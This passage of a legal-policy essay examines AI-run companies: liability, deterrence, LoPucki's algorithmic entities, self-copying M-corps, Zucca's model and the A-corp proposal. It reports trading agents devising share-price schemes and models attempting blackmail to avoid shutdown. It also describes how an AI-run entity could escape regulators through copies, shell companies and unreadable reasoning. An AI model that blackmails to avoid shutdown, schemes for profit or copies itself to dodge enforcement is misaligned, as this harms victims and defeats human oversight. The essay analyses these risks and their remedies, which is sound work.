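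Comer may not be able to take the inquiry much further. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records for upcoming investigations* (Sprunt, 2026) describes the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair. Garcia could continue the inquiry, but he has announced other priorities, starting with the Trump administration and the president's family.

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

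### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's proposed "non-human corporation" would reportedly need a human representative and a promoter (someone who sets up a company) with unlimited liability. The promoter would apparently remain liable however much capital the company had, whereas in Delaware the owner is normally protected from liability once the company has enough capital.

| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's non-human corporation |
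|---|---|---|
| Human role | A representative for the member and a point of contact | A representative, reportedly |
| Who is liable if the company cannot pay | Normally nobody, if it had enough capital when the agent acted | The promoter, without limit, reportedly |
| Main protection for creditors | Minimum capital and state supervision | The promoter's own assets |
| Status | Draft that nobody had introduced by 19 November 2026 | Proposed |

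How much this would help creditors depends on who can be a promoter. If Garden AIC were an Argentine company and Dana were its promoter, the owner of the burnt warehouse could claim the unpaid part of the $1 million from her savings. If Dana Tools could be the promoter instead, its liability would be unlimited, but the owner could collect only from Dana Tools' own assets, and it might have none.

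The new rule's effect also depends on which debts the promoter has to cover. Under Argentina's existing General Companies Law, the promoters of a corporation that raises its initial capital from the public have unlimited liability for the debts they incur in setting it up. If the new rule covered only setup debts, the promoter would have to pay the lawyer who registered the company but not the warehouse. If it covered all the company's debts, few people would be willing to act as promoter for an AI agent they could not predict, and those who did would have a strong reason to watch it.

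The human representative would be a check on the agent if they could refuse to sign its contracts. Otherwise, they would mainly give the authorities a name and address, as the member representative does in Delaware.

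## Liability, deterrence and the dispute over AI-run companies

When an AI-run company causes harm, the victim can normally collect only from the company, unless somebody else was also at fault. A court can fine the company or close it, but it cannot imprison software. Critics think this makes AI-run companies unusually dangerous. Other scholars think companies are the best way to make AI agents answer to the law, because a company has property that a court can take.

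### Who pays

Suppose Dana owns an ordinary LLC that holds $100,000, and an AI agent runs it. The agent wrongly tells a customer that a charger is safe to use with an old battery, and the resulting fire destroys his $1 million workshop. The LLC is responsible for what its software told him, but without insurance it can pay only a tenth of the loss.

Dana's limited liability does not protect her from her own carelessness. If she told the agent to close every sale and never tested its advice, the customer could sue her for negligence. If she was reasonably careful, the customer would have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. Courts usually do this only if the owner treated the company's money as her own and respecting the company's separate existence would allow a fraud or an injustice. An AI agent could make veil piercing harder because it can keep the accounts separate and file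 every form on time.

Having too little capital is rarely enough by itself to make a company's owner liable for its debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies with the same owner, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. The state's highest court would not make the owner pay merely because he had divided up his business, and said that the legislature could raise the insurance minimum. Someone could divide an AI-run business the same way at much lower cost, since no company would need its own drivers or managers.

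The customer could also sue the developer of the AI model. American law makes manufacturers pay for defective products even if they were careful, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. The developer can also argue that Dana chose the agent's goals and tools. A revised EU directive treats software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 as a product, but it compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for work, such as a business's workshop.

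California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was to blame. AB 316 would stop the LLC from blaming its agent, but it would not make Dana liable for the LLC's debts or increase the LLC's funds.

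### Who can be punished

American courts have convicted companies of crimes since at least 1909, usually by treating an employee's acts and intentions as the company's. If no employee was involved, prosecutors would have to find the intention elsewhere. Markovic reports that they might find it in the agent's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

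A person who orders an AI agent to commit a crime is guilty under ordinary criminal law. Some public-welfare laws also apply to people who gave no such order. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Dana could be similarly liable if her agent sold contaminated food. But most serious crimes require intent or recklessness, and if no person had either, nobody could go to prison for them.

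Blycha and colleagues observe that AI systems have no bodies or feelings through which punishment could influence them. A fine might still influence an agent that needs money to achieve its goals, but only if the company has enough to lose.

Suppose a company with $100,000 can make $1 million by breaking the law, and there is a 20 percent chance that a regulator will fine it. A fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. The table shows how much difference the offender's wealth makes.

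| Offender | Most it can lose | Average loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that has already paid out the $1 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | Gains $980,000 |
| Company that still has the $1 million | $1.1 million | $220,000 | Gains $780,000 |
| Rich company facing a $6 million fine | $6 million | $1.2 million | Loses $200,000 |
| The first company, if its manager would give up $5 million to avoid prison | $5.1 million | $1.02 million | Loses $20,000 |

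The violation would remain profitable for the second company unless the chance of a fine was above 91 percent. Neither of the first two results depends on AI, because a human-run company with the same assets would face the same fine. The last row shows the effect of having no human manager. Removing the manager therefore matters most for offences that actually lead to prison sentences. If the usual punishment is a fine, an AI-run company may be no harder to deter than any other company with little money.

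### LoPucki's argument

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, made the first detailed case that AI-run companies are dangerous. He defines an algorithmic entity as one whose algorithm makes its decisions without human participation, and which no human can still modify. He blames four features of corporate law:

- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most other kinds of company in most countries.
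- Companies can change the law that governs them quickly and easily, by moving to another jurisdiction.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they create, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
- Governments compete to sell company charters, which makes it almost impossible for any one of them to regulate algorithmic control.

LoPucki doubted that Bayern's memberless LLC was valid, but he accepted the version in which two LLCs own each other. He also thought the technique worked for corporations, which Bayern had considered impossible. To test this, he formed a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, with a charter that replaced the board of directors with BA 230 LLC as manager. The state accepted the filing. Its acceptance is weaker evidence than a court decision, because a filing office does not rule on the validity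 of every clause in a charter, but the statute does allow a charter to give the board's powers to others.

His claim about other countries seems too strong. German, Swiss and British companies generally need a human director, who may do whatever software recommends but can also refuse. His third point has held up better. He thought a bill requiring American companies to identify their controllers was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the government has since exempted almost every company from it.

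LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because criminal businesses such as money laundering benefit most from having no human in charge who could be imprisoned. One of his examples is a company that matches hired killers with customers and passes its fees through layers of shell companies.

Software can commit some crimes without a company. A program could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in Bitcoin, but it could not easily spend the money on a lease or open a bank account. It could invent a human identity, but that is itself a crime, and someone would eventually expect to meet the person. A company would give the program a lawful identity, and a company can send a different representative to each meeting without surprising anyone.

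Bayern anticipated such worries but saw "few systematic downsides" to memberless companies, because software can already do much the same with one willing human. LoPucki gives three reasons why removing that human makes things worse. An algorithm can be more ruthless, since there are things almost any person would refuse to do. It is harder to deter, because it has no friends or relatives to shame it and does not fear prison. And it can copy itself, while a human criminal has to recruit and trust each new partner.

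Copies could help an algorithm survive. When LoPucki wrote, forming a company cost as little as $70, and Delaware offered one-hour service for $1,000. If a court closed one copy, the others would be unaffected. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and suggests that an entity with a copy in each could expect one to survive. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one jurisdiction not adopting the ban would be about 65 percent. The chance would be lower if governments copied one another's laws, as they often do.

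LoPucki also has to explain why anybody would create a company they can neither own nor control. He suggests they might want to commit terrorism, satisfy their curiosity, help a favoured person or cause, or avoid liability. Founders could also profit by programming the algorithm to pay them any surplus. If a founder only instructed the algorithm to make money and it later committed a crime to do so, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime. Some motives would be harmless. For example, a donor might create such a company because she trusts software more than a charity's trustees to follow her instructions.

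His argument is strongest for a founder who deliberately builds a criminal company and walks away, and less convincing as a prediction about ordinary AI-run businesses. Andon Labs' agents in San Francisco and Stockholm have mostly lost money, and when agents in the earlier office-shop trial nearly broke the law, they seemed not to know the rules. A criminal company would also need humans to do its physical work, and the police could arrest them and seize their messages.

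LoPucki thinks governments should not allow even experiments with algorithmic entities. His main remedy is to end the competition to sell charters, because a ban would achieve little while companies could move elsewhere. Congress could impose minimum rules on every state, but founders could still go abroad. LoPucki thinks reform is unlikely and expects opposition from governments that depend on charter revenue, privacy advocates, people who believe in regulatory competition, and criminals who use anonymous companies.

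### Companies that multiply

*Human Indignity* (2018) described a simple version of the copying problem. An AI-run company could create a second, legally independent company to break the law on its behalf. The second company would then cease to exist, leaving nobody to punish.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) develops this idea in its discussion of machine corporations, or M-corps. In its scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one, the group files several court challenges at once, moves whatever assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

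Creditors can usually recover assets that a company gave away to avoid paying them, and a court may treat companies that share their money as one business. But these remedies are slow, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for damages. English courts can.

Pursuing these companies could also cost far more than replacing them. If legal fees are $20,000 per company and forming a new one costs $70, pursuing 1,000 companies would cost $20 million, while replacing them all would cost $70,000. This advantage is greatest for online businesses, because a shop cannot copy its lease, permits or stock. A new company also has to earn its customers' trust again.

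*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes corporate personhood as less of a concern because a state that creates a company can also dissolve it, so dissolution is a kind of off-switch. This is a good reason to distinguish a company's revocable rights from human rights. But an American regulator cannot dissolve a Marshall Islands company, and dissolving a company does not delete the software that ran it.

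Hoel and Aguirre also object on political grounds. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that an AI system running a company inherits all the rights that companies have gained over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Federal law bars companies formed abroad from doing this, so the danger comes from a Delaware company rather than one formed in the Marshall Islands. Copying would not give an AI agent more money, but it could make the source of the money harder to trace.

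Hoel expects AI systems to use any rights they get to argue for more. This prediction is speculative, and public opinion is currently against AI rights. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Aguirre, cites a June 2026 poll in *Should AIs be people too*. In that poll, 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll did not ask about companies, and voters who reject rights for AI might still accept an AI manager.

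### Many companies, one defect

Copying can also cause trouble when nobody intends harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an economic model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank of when limited liability for AI entities still leaves people with enough reason to be careful. Zucca's first concern resembles the problem in *Walkovszky*. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many companies with very little money in each. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each company then provides little protection.

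The second concern is that many of these companies would run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 garden shops use one model, and each shop is a separate company with $10,000. A defect in the model makes all of their agents give the same dangerous advice about batteries. If each shop causes $200,000 of damage, the total is $200 million. The shops can pay only $10 million between them, which leaves $190 million of their victims' losses uncompensated.

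Insurance works best when only a few customers have accidents in any one year. Here, every shop would make a claim at once. The shops could do little about it, because only the developer can repair the model.

Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators often make such a lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk, so that it has a reason to check the loans. Suppose the developer of the garden shops' model could spend $1 million on a test that would cut the chance of the defect from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test would prevent $2 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. It would save the developer $1.9 million on average if the developer had to pay all of the $190 million, but only $95,000 if it had to pay 5 percent.

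Zucca therefore concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much the developer works on safety, it should bear all the harm that defects in its model cause. Zucca adds that developers bear only a small fraction under current rules.

Even strict capital requirements may not solve the problem. Insurance regulation, for example, can require a company to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year can fall outside that standard, so the company may get no credit for making it less likely.

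Zucca's model still supports limited liability for AI entities if the law adds together the liabilities of companies under common control, makes developers pay for defects and hold capital to do so, and judges capital rules partly by the incentives they create. Zucca's analysis seems a better guide for legislators than the M-corp scenario because it depends only on companies that are cheap to form and a popular AI model, both of which already exist, and not on a criminal founder or rebellious AI.

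### The case for giving AI agents property and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the basic private-law rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. Their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of AI.

They consider a future in which powerful AI systems have goals that conflict with ours. If the law gives these systems no rights, each side's safest strategy is to permanently disable or destroy the other, even though the fight would badly harm both. Contract and property rights would give each side something to gain from leaving the other alone. *AI rights for human safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the article, quotes its comparison with international relations, where trade tends to promote peace. The post also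 says that societies will probably grant these rights, whether or not they should.

The argument depends on people still being able to supply something useful for AI systems' goals. Trade would give people little protection if an AI system could easily take what it needed, or no longer needed human labour. The argument also depends on courts reliably upholding AI systems' rights, since a right to property offers little security if the government can cancel it at any time. Neither condition matters much for today's AI-run shops, because their owners can switch the agent off.

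*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), from Google DeepMind, supports a more flexible approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. The law could therefore create an "individual" that can make contracts and face sanctions without having all the rights people have.

### The A-corp

Salib and Goldstein later applied their thinking to companies in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). The paper proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run but humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, as an ordinary corporation can.

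They start with the problem of identifying which AI agent did something. In their example, a user asks an agent to speed up her home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to creating the agent that approved the connection.

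Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting AI actor with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish it directly. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner may not know what her agent is planning. They point out that it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage.

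To support the view that AI agents act on goals of their own, they cite research in which trading agents, without being asked, developed schemes to inflate a company's share price and then sell the shares. They also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. LoPucki could use the same evidence to argue that such agents should not run companies.

An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to order supplies but not to borrow money. The law would recognise a contract or payment as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Investigators could trace the action to the company's owners, who would have to be identifiable humans.

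Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop consistent goals, which the certificate alone would not give them, because agents need money and computing power whatever their goals. A manager could lose the company's resources by giving broad permissions to an agent with different goals, so it would have a reason to check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that failed to do this would waste their money and close. The survivors would tend to have consistent goals and would avoid breaking the law if they would lose more than they gained by it.

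This process would take time, and some people would suffer harm before the badly organised A-corps ran out of money. The incentive would also be weaker if the owner could withdraw all the profits at any time, because the agent could not count on having the money later. But if she could not withdraw them, she might have little reason to own an A-corp.

### Where the two sides disagree

LoPucki's argument for a ban concerns entities that no human can modify. An A-corp does not meet that definition if its owner can replace the AI manager. The proposal is therefore less of a challenge to LoPucki than Arbel and colleagues suggest, since they present it as reversing his argument. Hoel and Aguirre would probably still object to the A-corp, because they want every company to have at least one human with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. The proposal requires human owners,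 but they do not have to supervise each decision.

A more important disagreement is whether losing property can deter an AI agent. LoPucki argues that survival matters to an algorithm only as a means to its goal, so threatening its survival may change its methods but not the goal. Arbel and colleagues reply that changing its methods is enough, because an agent will choose another method if crime uses up more resources than it brings in.

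The earlier figures suggest when each side would be right. A company with $100,000 and no expected future income loses little if a court closes it. Suppose the company also has customers and permits that will bring in $6 million over the next few years. A 20 percent chance of closure costs it $1.2 million on average, which is more than the $1 million it could make by breaking the law. But if it can form a new company for $70 and take its customers along, the threat of closure does little to deter it.

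Deterrence therefore depends on whether punishment follows the agent and its owner to their next company. The A-corp is meant to make an agent's position too valuable to abandon for a new company. Hoel and Aguirre assume that starting again will be easy. Current law is closer to their assumption, at least for a business that operates entirely online.

The two sides also disagree about whether to ban autonomous companies. Bayern argued that waiting for legislation would be too slow and refusing to recognise such companies would be too restrictive, so he preferred to experiment. LoPucki thinks the experiment could be impossible to reverse. Arbel and colleagues want legal rules to apply at points that businesses cannot easily avoid, such as access to American customers and computing power. This would answer part of LoPucki's worry about companies moving abroad, since an A-corp formed in a country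 with lax rules would still need customers and computing power.

### Testing the remedies

A rule requiring an accountable human would bring back the threat of prison, but only if that person could stop the agent and had a reason to do so. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to prevent people from taking the role for money. The company that expected to gain $980,000 by breaking the law could offer a stranger $200,000 to be its accountable human, and someone poor or about to leave the country might accept.

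Argentina's plan to give promoters unlimited liability would put their personal savings at risk too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the promoter must be human, so a founder could not use another company as the promoter. Unlimited liability does little if the promoter has no money. A better rule would require the accountable human to carry insurance, serve only a few companies rather than act as nominee for thousands, and have the power to shut the agent down.

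Hoel and Aguirre also recommend a national registry in which each AI agent has an identifier, like a car's licence plate, that links it to a human supervisor. This would help investigators most when an agent was trying to do business honestly. A supplier could refuse an order from an unregistered agent, and regulators could see when two apparently separate companies used the same agent.

A criminal agent would not have to show its identifier to the people it harmed. The A-corp's certificate has the same weakness. A bank can insist on seeing the certificate before making a loan, but an agent breaking into a computer network would not present it. A registry would also have to decide whether a copy or an updated version counts as a new agent. Linking each registration to the owner and the underlying model would make it harder to escape a bad record by changing the agent's name.

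Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. The ban would be hard to enforce against someone running a modified model on private computers. Shifting liability seems more practical because it would give developers a reason to keep usable logs even if nobody inspected them in advance.

Capital and insurance requirements do more to compensate victims than to deter violations. A minimum capital requirement like the one in Delaware's draft bill would guarantee some compensation. But to make the $1 million violation unprofitable, the company would need more than $5 million at stake, which would exclude most small businesses. Compulsory insurance is cheaper, and an insurer could charge more for an agent that nobody had tested. The insurer would still struggle with a defect that affected every customer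 at once, so Zucca's proposal to make developers pay is also needed.

Zucca's rule on common control would prevent Dana from limiting her losses by splitting one shop into ten companies. It would be harder to apply to ten companies owned by strangers who all hired the same agent. The companies would have no common owner, and it would be unfair to make each stranger liable for the others' losses. It would be more sensible to hold the developer liable, or whoever operates the agent for all ten.

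Excluding M-corps from banking could have the greatest effect, because banks can refuse a customer before any harm occurs. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force could update its standards to cut them off. Banks already ask companies to name a senior manager, but they would also need to ask whether that person can overrule the software, and check the answer periodically.

A complete ban on accounts would also shut out honest AI-run businesses and push some of them towards stablecoins, where they are harder to supervise. It would be better to offer an account to any company that registers its agent, carries insurance and names a human who can stop it. Most shops would accept those terms, because they need to take card payments and pay rent. A business that sells only digital services for cryptocurrency could refuse them, and it would also be the easiest kind of company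 to copy.
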